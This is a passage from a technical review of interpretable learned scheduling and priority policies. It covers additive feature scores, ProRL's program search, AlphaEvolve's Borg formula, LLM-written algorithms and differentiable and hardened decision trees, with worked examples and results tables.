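Another covers rankings. If the learned score is within ε of S\* everywhere, it correctly orders any two tasks whose true scores differ by more than 2ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, P would still rank above Q, because its lead of 0.60 exceeds 0.2. The chosen task's true score is also at most 2ε below the best available. This limits the loss at a single decision, but not the loss in return when choices affect later states.

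The transfer theorem states that two systems have the same best score if, for any given task features, the training signal has the same distribution in both, even if the number of tasks and the mix of features differ. The proof uses a simpler loss than FSP's, one that compares a single task's score with a single signal. The theorem also requires that curves and surfaces can represent the best score exactly, because otherwise the best approximation depends on which features are common.

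The condition fails in the base station experiment because the reward includes overflow penalties for all users, so the expected reward for serving a given user is lower in a larger system. This doesn't necessarily change the ranking, since the immediate overflow penalty is the same whichever user the station picks.

### Transfer to other numbers of tasks

Je-Gal and Lee first tested FSP on a problem with a known S\*, the sum of four curves and one surface. At every step the simulator presented eight tasks with new random features, and the reward was the chosen task's S\* plus noise. The learned score put 99.5 per cent of pairs in the right order with eight tasks and about 99.4 per cent with 4, 16 or 32. Its average distance from S\* was 0.013. S\* averages about 1.8 and a centred S averages zero, so this comparison presumably ignores constants, which don't affect rankings. The test shows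 that FSP can recover an additive score when one exists, but it cannot reveal a conflict between priority and value, because choices didn't affect later tasks.

In the base station, inventory and warehouse tasks, choices do affect the future. Je-Gal and Lee trained FSP once on each task, with 10 candidates, and applied it without retraining to 5, 10, 15 and 20 candidates with different mixes of features. They did the same with an estimated Whittle index, which also scores each task separately. Six other learning methods take all the candidates' features as one fixed-length list, so they needed separate training for each number of candidates. The table gives average rewards (higher is better).

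| Task and number of candidates | FSP | Whittle index | Best of the six | Worst of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base station, training system (10) | 0.109 | 0.114 | 0.129 | 0.094 |
| Base station, new systems (5) | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.131 | −0.073 |
| Base station, new systems (20) | −0.781 | −0.888 | −0.752 | −2.609 |
| Inventory, training system (10) | −0.353 | −0.344 | −0.355 | −0.566 |
| Inventory, new systems (5) | −0.206 | −0.231 | −0.127 | −0.232 |
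| Inventory, new systems (20) | −0.726 | −0.921 | −0.742 | −1.052 |
| Warehouse, training system (10) | 0.823 | 0.737 | 0.884 | 0.446 |
| Warehouse, new systems (5) | 0.630 | 0.596 | −0.610 | −10.913 |
| Warehouse, new systems (20) | 0.649 | 0.605 | 0.545 | −92.641 |

FSP was never the best method on the base station task, though it was close to the best with 20 users. In the warehouse it did best on new systems of every size, and several other methods failed badly. The inventory result for 20 items is uncertain because Je-Gal and Lee report two different rewards for the best competitor, a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q values). The reward is −0.742 in one table and −0.722 in another, and the second figure would put the network just ahead of FSP.

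These results support scoring tasks separately more clearly than they support readable curves, because the Whittle index also kept a positive reward in every warehouse test. They lack a comparison with an ordinary neural network that scores each candidate separately with the same weights. *RESCHED* uses this kind of network to score each pairing of an operation with a machine. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether restricting the score to curves and surfaces improves, harms or has no effect on transfer.

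A network that accepts any number of options doesn't necessarily choose well among them. *SCALE* (2026) describes a scheduler that assigns work to servers and reports that its decisions got worse when the number of servers differed from the number in training. The scheduler's summary of the whole system had shifted. FSP has no such summary, so a task's score cannot shift in this way, but the correct priorities may still change with the number of tasks.

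### When the choice depends on the other tasks

A score computed from one task's features cannot express a preference that depends on which other tasks are waiting. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) calls a choice context-dependent if x is chosen over y in one set of options and y over x in another. Choosing tasks at random with a softmax over the scores does not remove this limit, because the odds of picking P over Q are exp((S(P) − S(Q))/τ) whatever other tasks are waiting.

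Suppose a worker has two hours and each task takes one hour. A single order pays 4. A half-order pays nothing alone, but two matching halves pay 10.

| Waiting tasks (invented) | Best total if a single goes first | Best total if a half goes first | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half, two singles | 8 | 4 | S(single) > S(half) |
| Two halves, one single | 4 | 10 | S(half) > S(single) |

No fixed pair of scores gives the best first choice in both cases. More training data or finer curves wouldn't help.

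The objection doesn't apply where the Gittins index is optimal, but that optimality requires tasks to develop independently and stay unchanged while they wait. Independence alone isn't enough. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) gives an example with three independent processes that keep changing while the agent attends to something else. The best choice between the first two depends on the state of the third, and the best index policy falls short of the optimum by a constant factor.

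The same reversal can occur when an agent chooses what to inspect. In an example from *Selecting Computations* (2012), the agent can inspect options before choosing one. Each inspection reveals an option's value but subtracts 0.2 from the return. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. Option 3 has a known value. If that value is 0, the agent should inspect option 1 first, which has an expected return of 1.05, compared with 1.0125 for inspecting option 2 first. If it is 1, the agent should inspect option 2 first, which has an expected return of 1.2, compared with 1.1375 for option 1.

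Je-Gal and Lee reply that an exact additive score may not exist when tasks affect one another, and that FSP then learns an approximation that captures the main reusable part of the priorities. This fits the base station results, where users interact strongly and FSP still came close to the best method with 20 users. The explanation is still faithful because the agent does choose by the score. The approximation can still lead the agent to choose the wrong task, but readers can see which feature effects led to that choice.

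They also suggest adding terms for the state of the whole system. A term that depends only on the system, such as the total queue length, adds the same amount to every task's score, so it can't change their order. A term that combines a task's features with the state of the system can. In the invented example, a feature that records whether a matching half is waiting would be enough for the first choice.

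Pfannschmidt and colleagues add the missing information as a term for pairs of tasks. A task's total score is its own score plus the average of its pair scores with the other tasks present. Suppose a single's own score is 4, a half's is 0, and the pair score is 10 for two halves and 0 for any other pair. A half beside two singles still scores 0, but a half beside another half and a single scores (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and goes before the single. The explanation that the half goes first because its match is waiting is still readable. But a task's score now changes when other tasks arrive or leave, and the number of pairs to evaluate grows with the square of the number of tasks.

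## Can a short program decide which task goes first?

A program can account for the other waiting tasks by checking the state of the whole system before it compares any two tasks. In the example with half-orders and singles, the rule "if two matching halves are waiting, do a half, otherwise do a single" gives the best first choice in both cases, which no fixed pair of scores can do. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents ProRL, a method that searches for such programs. It applies to job shops, where each job is a fixed sequence of operations and each operation needs a particular machine. It aims to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last operation ends.

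### ProRL's grammar

A ProRL program is either the name of a dispatching rule or an if-else statement that contains two smaller programs. Hu and colleagues write this as

E := h | if B then E₁ else E₂,

where h is a rule and B is a condition.

The program picks one of five dispatching rules, which then selects the job. The five are first in, first out; shortest processing time, which here compares only the jobs' next operations; most work remaining; most operations remaining; and least operations remaining. Factories already use such rules, so the program's output is familiar to the people who run the shop.

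Each condition tests whether a weighted sum of five concepts, plus a constant, is above zero. A concept is a human-named feature computed from the raw state.

| Concept | What it measures |
|---|---|
| LD, machine load balance | Difference between the highest and lowest machine load, divided by the highest |
| AM, available machine ratio | Share of machines that are free |
| AO, available operation ratio | Share of operations that can start now |
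| JD, job remaining time balance | Difference between the most and least work left in any job, divided by the most |
| ST, shortest operation remaining time balance | Difference between the longest and shortest unscheduled operation, divided by the longest |

Some of the names can mislead. A high "balance" means that loads or durations are unequal. The printed formula for LD counts only the shortest operation on each machine, although the name suggests the machine's total load.

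### How the search finds a program

ProRL has to find both a structure (which conditions and rules, in which order) and the weights in each condition. It starts with a random program and makes ten altered copies. To alter a program, ProRL either removes part of it and regrows that part at random from the grammar, or replaces one rule with another.

ProRL then keeps each copy's structure fixed and searches for good weights by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the weights tried so far and the makespans they produced. The model predicts the makespan for untried weights and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. ProRL next tries weights that are likely to give a good result or whose predictions are very uncertain. After 20 to 30 trials per copy, ProRL keeps the best program among the copies and the original, and alters that one next.

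Hu and colleagues usually allow 10,000 episodes, each a complete simulated schedule. If each trial takes one episode, this is enough to test roughly 330 to 500 structures.

ProRL's only reward is the negative of the makespan, given at the end of each episode. It doesn't estimate Q values or follow a gradient, so it is reinforcement learning only in the sense that it solves a Markov decision process by trial and error. Unlike some earlier methods for finding programs, it doesn't need a trained neural network to copy.

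### One decision of the published program

Hu and colleagues publish a program that ProRL found:

- If 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0, apply most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0, apply least operations remaining.
- Otherwise, apply shortest processing time.

Suppose that three jobs are waiting for Machine 1 in an invented shop with four machines. Machine 1 and one other machine are free.

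| Job (invented) | Next operation, on Machine 1 | Later operations on Machines 2, 3 and 4 | Operations left | Work left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 hours | none, 4 hours, none | 2 | 8 hours |
| Y | 2 hours | 6, 1 and 5 hours | 4 | 14 hours |
| Z | 3 hours | 10, 4 and 3 hours | 4 | 20 hours |

Half the machines are free, so AM is 0.5. Three of the ten unscheduled operations can start, so AO is 0.3. The machines have 9, 16, 9 and 8 hours of work left, so if load means total work, LD is (16 − 8)/16 = 0.5. JD is (20 − 8)/20 = 0.6, and ST is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9.

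| Term | Value (invented) | Contribution to the test for most work remaining | Contribution to the test for least operations remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 1.000 | −1.110 |
| LD | 0.5 | 0.395 | −0.120 |
| AM | 0.5 | −0.420 | 0.830 |
| AO | 0.3 | 0.360 | 0.405 |
| JD | 0.6 | −0.504 | −1.188 |
| ST | 0.9 | −1.656 | 1.314 |
| Total | | −0.825 | 0.131 |

The program therefore applies the least-operations-remaining rule, which puts Job X first. The shortest-processing-time rule would have put Y first, and the most-work-remaining rule would have put Z first. The printed formula for LD would give a value of 0.83 and totals of −0.562 and 0.051, which lead to the same choice.

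X went before Y because X has two operations left and Y has four. The program compared the jobs by operations left mainly because their durations vary widely. ST, the term for this variation, is the largest term in favour of the "least operations remaining" rule and the largest against the "most work remaining" rule.

If only ST changes, the program uses least operations remaining when ST is above about 0.81, shortest processing time when it is between about 0.45 and 0.81, and most work remaining when it is below about 0.45. If the longest operation takes 10 hours, ST is 0.81 when the shortest takes about 1.9 hours and 0.45 when the shortest takes about 5.5 hours.

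The switch can move a job to the front because one of its later operations has become longer. Suppose Y's operation on Machine 3 takes 2 hours instead of 1. ST falls to 0.8, the total for least operations remaining falls to −0.015, and the rule switches to shortest processing time, which puts Y first. A dispatcher who looked only at the rule in force would see that Y has the shortest next operation, but that was also true before the change.

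### What a reader can take from the weights

Hu and colleagues argue that linear conditions make it easy to analyse which features matter. The signs of the weights are easy to read, but their sizes are a poor guide to a concept's importance because concepts vary over different ranges. In a shop with 15 machines where every job visits each machine once, only one operation in 15 can be available at the start. AO is then at most 0.07 and contributes at most 0.08 to the test for most work remaining, even though its weight is the second largest of the five. ST, by contrast, stays close to 1 as long as one very short and one very long operation are waiting.

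Hu and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4.1, a language model, to explain the program. Its summary links the most-work-remaining rule to times when "resources are balanced". That fits the negative weights on JD and ST, but the weight on LD is positive, so unequal machine loads make the rule more likely. Hu and colleagues suggest automatically checking that such explanations mention only concepts in the program and match the signs of the weights. This summary would fail that check if "resources" means machines.

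A reader can prove some properties of the program directly. For instance, when ST is 1, the program never applies the most-work-remaining rule if AO is 0.04 or less. Even with LD at 1 and AM and JD at 0, the total is then 1.00 + 0.79 + 0.048 − 1.84, just below zero. Hu and colleagues instead illustrate verification with a plot of 20,000 uniformly sampled states, in which the three rules form separate clusters. The plot shows roughly where each rule applies, but it isn't a proof, and a real shop may never reach many of those states.

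They have not tested whether people find the programs understandable and leave human studies to future work. Applying the published program by hand requires calculating five concepts from the state of the shop, plus ten multiplications and two comparisons. The maximum depth of four allows much longer programs. If depth counts the tests along one path, a full program could contain 15 tests with 90 weights.

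### How good are the schedules?

Hu and colleagues compared ProRL with several alternatives on standard job shop instances. The neural selector in the table below is a network that uses the same five concepts to pick among the same five rules. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that changes a network in small steps. The selector has about 4,900 adjustable numbers, based on its layer sizes, while the published program has 12. CP-SAT, a general-purpose constraint solver, had an hour for each instance. Each gap is the percentage by which the makespan exceeded that of the best known schedule. The gaps are taken from the paper's tables; its text gives slightly different figures for some of them.

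| Benchmark (jobs × machines) | Best single rule | Neural selector | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Best end-to-end network | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taillard 15 × 15 | 17.71 | 16.96 | 13.57 | 9.14 | 6.50 | 0.02 |
| Taillard 30 × 20 | 23.44 | 20.83 | 19.18 | 14.87 | 12.70 | 2.80 |
| Taillard 50 × 20 | 16.57 | 16.67 | 11.86 | 7.08 | 6.70 | 2.80 |
| Taillard 100 × 20 | 7.74 | 7.06 | 4.19 | 1.02 | 1.70 | 3.90 |
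| DMU 20 × 15 | 22.84 | 23.25 | 18.31 | 13.40 | 11.30 | 1.80 |
| DMU 50 × 20 | 24.06 | 21.15 | 19.57 | 14.36 | 15.00 | 4.80 |

ProRL had a smaller gap than the neural selector and the best single rule in all 16 size groups of the two benchmarks, even when the best rule was chosen separately for each instance. The end-to-end networks choose operations directly or improve complete schedules, without using named rules. In 13 of the 16 groups, at least one of these networks beat ProRL. CP-SAT beat ProRL in every group except the largest, with 100 jobs and 20 machines.

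ProRL's advantage over the neural selector could come from its training method rather than from using programs to choose rules. Hu and colleagues point out that PPO has to estimate the value of intermediate states from a reward that arrives only at the end, while ProRL needs only the final makespan. Searching for the network's weights the way ProRL searches for programs would separate the effect of the training method from the effect of using a program.

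ProRL also trains a new program for each instance and measures the makespan on that same instance. If the simulation has no randomness, ProRL's result is in effect the shortest schedule from up to 10,000 attempts. Choosing rules at random left gaps of 12.6 to 35.8 per cent, but those figures presumably don't come from picking the best of many runs. A fairer comparison would use the best of 10,000 random runs.

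Training on one instance also limits what people can learn from reading the program. A factory whose jobs change daily would have to search for a new program and read it each day, or reuse an old one that hasn't been tested on the new jobs. But the search is quick, taking about 22 minutes per instance with 10,000 episodes and 50 seconds with 100 episodes, compared with about 77 minutes for the neural selector on the Taillard instances.

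Five rules may also be too few. On an instance with six jobs and six machines, ProRL, the neural selector and the best single rule all finished 7.27 per cent above the optimum found by CP-SAT. Since 10,000 episodes should be ample for such a small problem, the gap probably comes from the five rules or the concepts rather than the search.

### Does a deeper program come closer to the optimum?

Hu and colleagues offer a theorem about depth. Let V\* be the value of the best policy for choosing among the rules, and Vᵖ the value of the best program with depth d. They state that, for every state s,

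|V\*(s) − Vᵖ(s)| ≤ (L_V + L_Q) cᵈ / (1 − γ).

L_V and L_Q limit how quickly values change as the concepts change, γ is the discount factor, and c is a number below 1. If c were 0.5, each additional level of depth would halve the bound.

The proof treats each state as a point in a five-dimensional cube, with one coordinate for each concept. Each test cuts a region of the cube in two, and the program applies one rule throughout each final region. If the states in a region are close together, the same rule should be nearly right for all of them. The theorem therefore assumes that each part is at most c times the size of the region that was cut. "Size" has to mean diameter, the greatest distance between two states in the region, because the proof relies on distances between states.

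The published program violates this assumption at its first test. With the concepts in the order LD, AM, AO, JD, ST, the state (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) gives a total of 0.11 and the state (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) gives 0.36. Both totals are positive, so the program applies the most work remaining rule in each state. These states are opposite corners of the cube, so the cut removed part of the cube without reducing its diameter, and no c below 1 fits.

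More favourable cuts shrink the diameter only slowly. Cutting the cube in half along one concept reduces the diameter by about 8 per cent, from √5 (2.24) to √4.25 (2.06). Four such cuts, each along a different concept, reduce it by about 37 per cent, to 1.41, although each region then has only a sixteenth of the cube's volume. The bound is also loose at the discount factor of 0.99 that Hu and colleagues used for the neural selector, because dividing by 1 − γ makes the bound 100 times larger.

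A deeper grammar includes every shallower program, so raising the depth limit can't make the best available program worse. How much it helps has to be measured in experiments. Hu and colleagues set the maximum depth at four, following earlier work, and do not report results for other depths.

### When a network chooses the rule

Many schedulers have readable rules but use a network to choose among them, as Tang and colleagues' does. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (Lassoued, Gobachew and colleagues, 2026) is another example. A hyper-heuristic chooses among simpler heuristics, in this case seven dispatching rules. A network trained by PPO takes the state of the shop as input and gives each rule a probability. The most probable rule then picks the next operation from those that can start.

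On eight Taillard instances, the network that chooses among named rules had an average makespan of 2,860, compared with 2,908 for the best single rule on each instance. An earlier network from the same group, which picks operations directly, averaged 2,869 and produced shorter schedules on four of the eight. Restricting the network to named rules therefore lengthened schedules little, if at all, on average.

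Lassoued and colleagues say the named rules improve interpretability. In their example, the network gives the rule "most work remaining" a probability of 80 per cent, which they read as a preference for jobs with a lot of work left under current conditions. An observer can check that the chosen job has the most work left. But the probability doesn't show which conditions led to the preference or what would have to change for another rule to take over, whereas ProRL's conditions show both.

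The probabilities can also mislead when several rules would pick the same job, because the network may divide its probability among them for no practical reason. First-in-first-out, longest waiting time and shortest processing sequence all gave the same makespan on each of the eight instances. Lassoued and colleagues observed such ties between rules and found that alternating between the tied rules left the makespan unchanged.

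Their selector also keeps each rule for five steps before choosing again. When it chose at every step instead, its average makespan was 2,915, which was worse than with the five-step commitment and slightly worse than the best single rule. Lassoued and colleagues attribute the benefit of commitment to clearer feedback, because each choice accounts for a larger part of the schedule. But the rule in use may have been chosen based on the state of the shop up to four decisions ago, so an explanation based on the current state could cite conditions that played no part in the choice.

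For four of these instances, Hu and colleagues report makespans for ProRL that are about 6 to 13 per cent shorter. The simulators evidently differ, because on one instance Hu and colleagues report 2,208 time units for first in, first out, while Lassoued and colleagues report 2,089. The comparison suggests that readable conditions needn't make rule selection worse, but a fair test would have to run both methods in the same simulator.

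### AlphaEvolve's formula for Google's data centres

Language models can also write priority code directly. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly propose changes to a program. An evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system stores it so that good versions can serve as examples for later proposals. This evolutionary search does not train the resulting policy by reinforcement learning.

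One result is a formula for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It scores machines for a waiting job, so it decides where a job runs and not which job goes first. The same kind of score could rank jobs, however, and the formula is one of the few learned priority rules in large-scale use. Let c be the job's CPU requirement divided by the machine's free CPU, and m the same ratio for memory. The score is

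−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The variables c and m are called "residuals" in the code, but they measure the share of free capacity the job would take up, not what would be left. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory.

| Machine (invented) | Free CPUs and memory | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.00 | −3.00 |
| 2 | 10 and 5 GB | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.25 | −5.25 |
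| 3 | 20 and 40 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.00 | −2.20 |

Machine 3 gets the job. Machine 1 ranks above Machine 2 entirely because of the ratio terms, which are lowest when the job would use the same share of CPU and memory. The job would leave Machine 2 with 8 free CPUs but only 1 GB of memory, so most of those CPUs would probably sit idle. Novikov and colleagues call such resources stranded, and their project aimed to reduce them. An engineer who knows that goal can immediately explain the ratio terms.

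The formula also ranks Machine 3 above Machine 1 because the job would use a smaller share of its free capacity. Both machines would remain balanced, so avoiding stranded resources doesn't explain this ranking, and Novikov and colleagues give no other reason for it.

AlphaEvolve started from the formula already in use and tested new versions in a simulator built from historical workloads. The final version outperformed the old one on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google introduced it across all its data centres, measurements showed that it kept an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's total computing resources from being stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) stated in May 2025 that the formula had been in production for more than a year.

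Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over a deep reinforcement learning approach because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They publish no figures for the comparison, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or how much effort went into the alternative. Their other reasons are easier to assess from the formula, which fits on a few lines. Borg applies it only to machines already found able to run the job, so an error in the score can't send a job to an unsuitable machine. Borg also considers other objectives when assigning a job, so the score alone doesn't always explain where the job went.

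AlphaEvolve can evolve programs of several hundred lines, which few people could work through by hand. Users can include simplicity among the evaluation criteria, and a language model then grades the programs on it.

### Scheduling algorithms from a single prompt

Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, tested whether language models can write good algorithms without an evolutionary search. Each model received one prompt that described the problem mathematically without suggesting a method, and could run Python code for up to an hour in total. The resulting policies are code, as with AlphaEvolve. The language model may run simulations to tune them, but no reinforcement learning takes place on the scheduling problem.

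Baek distinguishes two tasks. In the easier one, the model is given the numbers for a single instance and writes a policy for it. In the other, it is given only a class of problems with broad ranges for the numbers, and must write an algorithm that produces a policy for any instance within 30 seconds. ProRL's programs correspond to the easier task, since each is fitted to one instance.

One of the study's three areas is queueing networks, where a controller chooses between tasks by deciding which queue each server works on. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model Baek tested, matched the optimal cost on seven small instances. On six larger ones, where the optimum is unknown, Baek compared it with the best published method for each instance, including networks trained by PPO. The algorithm written for the whole class reduced the cost by an average of 5.0 per cent and matched or beat the published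 method on five of the six. The policies written for single instances reduced the cost by an average of 5.5 per cent but matched or beat the published method on only four.

The code for the six larger instances is a variant of a known rule, weighted maximum pressure, which gives priority to queues that are long compared with the queues they feed. Recognising a known rule makes it easier to test what the model added, as a case study on inventory shows. The model wrote a formula for how much stock to order, and Baek noticed that setting one coefficient to zero turned it into an existing policy, so the only new element was a term for the uncertainty of future stock. Baek could refit the formula with and without this term to measure its effect, an experiment that would be much harder to design for a neural network.

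The study found no major new algorithmic principle in either case. The models adapted and tuned ideas from the literature, and Baek can't tell how well they would do on problems without an established literature. The benchmark instances or their solutions may also have appeared in the training data. Baek partly addressed this by also testing the algorithms on new instances.

Results also depended on how broadly the prompt defined the problem. When Baek asked for one algorithm for queueing networks in general, that algorithm performed much worse than ones written for each type of network. The model had returned a generic policy that failed on some types. A user could read the code to see which rule it applies, but would still have to simulate the particular network to learn whether the rule works well there.

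## How are decision trees trained to choose tasks?

ProRL and AlphaEvolve find a good rule by testing many candidates. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent instead. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the result, then changes each number slightly in the direction that improves the result. Researchers would like to train decision trees with established reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO, but these rely on gradient descent, which doesn't work on an ordinary tree.

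### Why an ordinary tree has no useful gradient

Suppose a tree gives high priority to tasks that last an hour or less. Of the invented tasks A, B and C, which take 3, 1 and 2 hours, only B qualifies. Raising the threshold to 1.1 hours changes no choice and therefore no reward. Nothing changes until the threshold reaches 2 hours, when C also qualifies. Away from such jumps the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show whether to raise or lower the threshold. The choice of feature has the same problem, because a node tests either duration or waiting cost, and no small change leads from one to the other.

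Standard methods for growing decision trees don't use gradients, but they need labelled examples. One such method is CART, which *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) uses for comparison. CART adds one test at a time, picking the test that best separates examples with different labels. A reinforcement learning agent receives only rewards, so it has no correct choices to use as labels.

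### Soft tests and soft leaves

A differentiable tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) developed such trees as policies. Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, adapted them to scheduling. In their version, the probability that a node's test comes out true is

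y = σ(α Σⱼ ψⱼ(βⱼxⱼ − φⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here xⱼ is the value of feature j, βⱼ rescales it and φⱼ is its threshold. The feature's test value, βⱼxⱼ − φⱼ, is positive if the feature passes its own test. The weight ψⱼ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the feature counts in this node, and α sets how sharply the probability rises from 0 to 1.

Each leaf holds a probability for every action. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the test probabilities along its path. The tree's probability for an action is the average of the leaves' probabilities for that action, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. A small change in any weight or threshold slightly changes the action probabilities, so gradient descent can train the tree. But every leaf contributes to every choice, so a reader can't explain a choice by following a single path.

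### How hardening can change the choice

Researchers therefore harden the tree after training, turning it back into an ordinary one. Paleja and colleagues keep only the feature with the largest weight in each node, make the test a strict yes or no, and reduce each leaf to its most probable action.

Hardening a decision tree can change which task it chooses. Suppose a node compares Tasks P and Q, and P is slightly more urgent but Q has waited much longer.

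| Invented node | Urgency | Waiting time | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weight | 0.55 | 0.45 | | |
| Test value | +0.1 | −0.4 | | |
| Soft test | +0.055 | −0.180 | −0.125 | Probably false |
| Hard test | +0.1 | dropped | +0.1 | True |

The leaf for a true test picks P with probability 0.9, and the leaf for a false test picks Q with probability 0.9. With α = 10, the soft test is true with probability 0.22, so the soft tree picks Q 72 per cent of the time. The hardened tree always picks P. "P went first because it is more urgent" correctly explains the hardened tree's choice, but the soft tree produced by training usually picked Q because Q had waited longer.

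The soft and hard tests are more likely to disagree when the weights are spread more evenly. With an urgency value of +0.1, they disagree whenever the value for waiting time is below about −0.12. If the weights were 0.95 and 0.05, the soft sum would be +0.075 and the two tests would agree.

The hardened tree can also disagree with the soft tree when hardening drops no features. Suppose another invented node tests a single feature and is true with probability 0.6. The true leaf favours Q by 55 to 45, and the false leaf always picks P. The soft tree picks P with probability 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.67, but the hardened tree follows the true branch and picks Q. The soft tree averages the true leaf's weak preference for Q with the false leaf's strong preference for P, and hardening discards the preference for P.

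### Learning from human schedulers

Paleja and colleagues built their Personalized Neural Trees to copy how people schedule. Of the tree methods, theirs is the closest to choosing between tasks. The trees learn from records of which task a person chose in each situation. This is imitation learning, because the trees are trained to match the person's choices and receive no reward for good schedules.

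The method turns each decision into comparisons between the chosen task and every rejected one. The tree's input is the difference between the two tasks' features, plus features of the general situation. The difference "chosen minus rejected" is labeled 1, and the reverse is labeled 0. With 20 tasks waiting, one decision produces 38 training examples, two for each of the 19 rejected tasks.

| Comparison (invented tasks, B chosen) | Waiting cost | Duration | Label |
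|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| B minus C | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| A minus B | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| C minus B | +1 | +1 | 0 |

A tree could fit these four examples with the test "is the task shorter?". The test "does the task have a lower waiting cost?" would fit them equally well, although the cμ worker who made the choice prefers higher waiting costs. A decision to do B before D, which takes as long as B but has a lower waiting cost, would rule out the second test.

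A path through such a tree is a contrastive explanation, because each test concerns a difference between two tasks. To make the final choice, the method adds up each task's results against all its rivals and picks the task with the highest total. If the hardened tree gives a yes or no to each comparison, the total is a count of wins. Suppose five tasks are waiting. P beats Q but loses to the other three, while Q beats those three, and each of them beats P and one of the other two. Q has three wins, P has one and the rest have two each, so the scheduler does Q, even though P beats Q in a direct comparison. Without the other three tasks, it would do P. As with the pair scores of Pfannschmidt and colleagues, the choice depends on which other tasks are waiting, so a single path no longer explains it.

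#### One tree for many people

People schedule tasks differently, so a single tree trained on everyone's choices may not fit any one person well. Paleja and colleagues give each person an embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts along with the tree. The tree's nodes can test these numbers as well as the features. A second tree predicts the embedding from the person's choices, and training rewards accurate predictions so that the embeddings come to reflect real differences in behaviour. For a new person, the method starts from the average embedding and adjusts it after each observed decision, leaving the tree unchanged.

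A test such as "is the second embedding number above 0.3?" has no obvious meaning. But for one known person the embedding is constant, so the test always has the same result, and a reader can delete it to get a smaller tree over named features. Finding the embedding still requires the soft tree, which the researchers run before or alongside the hardened one.

#### Accuracy before and after hardening

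Paleja and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first is a small artificial problem with two hidden decision rules. In the second, artificial schedulers assign 20 tasks to two agents, and each scheduler weighs deadlines, distance and task number differently. In the third, a taxi driver can pick up a passenger in the city, where there may be up to an hour of traffic, or in a village, where the wait may be up to an hour. The figures below are the percentages of choices each tree predicted correctly.

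| Data | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Ordinary tree with embeddings | Ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem | 97.30 | 96.13 | 53.66 | 55.76 |
| Artificial scheduling | 96.13 | 99.66 | 32.85 | 32.4 |
| Taxi | 88.22 | 77.73 | 87.85 | 74.90 |

The paper's main result is 88.22 per cent accuracy on real planning data, achieved by the soft tree, which nobody can read as a set of simple tests. Hardening the tree lowered its accuracy by more than ten points, to about one point above the best earlier method. An ordinary tree given the learned embeddings as extra inputs did almost as well as the soft tree, so most of the benefit on this problem seems to come from knowing whose choices to predict. On artificial scheduling, the ordinary tree with embeddings failed, and hardening the soft tree slightly raised its accuracy.

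The "real" data are trips generated from decision trees that people wrote for the taxi problem. People wrote 98 trees, and the researchers used the 70 that completed the task. The data therefore reflect rules that people wrote down, not choices they made while driving. Because those rules were trees, the test probably favours methods that learn trees.

High accuracy doesn't mean the schedules are good, because a tree that perfectly copies a poor scheduler scores 100 per cent. But a factory that wants to preserve an experienced planner's habits may have no reward function to train on, which makes imitation the practical choice. In a user study, participants found the hardened trees easier to follow than neural networks.

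Later researchers have mostly trained tree policies to copy neural networks, while a smaller group has trained them on reward.

### Training the hard tree directly with SYMPOL

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which avoids hardening by using an ordinary tree with hard, single-feature tests throughout training. The policy that acts and collects reward is therefore the same one that people later read.

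SYMPOL works around the missing gradient by calculating updates differently from actions. To choose an action, it keeps the highest-weighted feature in each node, applies the sigmoid function σ to its test value and rounds the result to 0 or 1. In the invented node, urgency has the larger weight and a test value of +0.1. The sigmoid gives 0.525, which rounds to 1, so the test is true. To calculate an update, SYMPOL ignores the rounding and the selection of a single feature. It uses the slope of the sigmoid, about 0.25 at this point, instead of the true slope of zero. Researchers call this a straight-through gradient. It gives training a direction, but an update can make the tree worse because this isn't the true gradient.

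Trees are also less stable to train than networks. A new test at the top of the tree can send many states down different paths and change choices throughout the policy. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. It uses an ordinary neural network to estimate the value of each state during training, as in the inventory policy of Siems and colleagues, so only the tree has to be readable.

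Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with a soft tree, the same soft tree after hardening, and a neural network. The table gives average rewards on five control tasks (higher is better).

| Control task | Neural network | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | SYMPOL |
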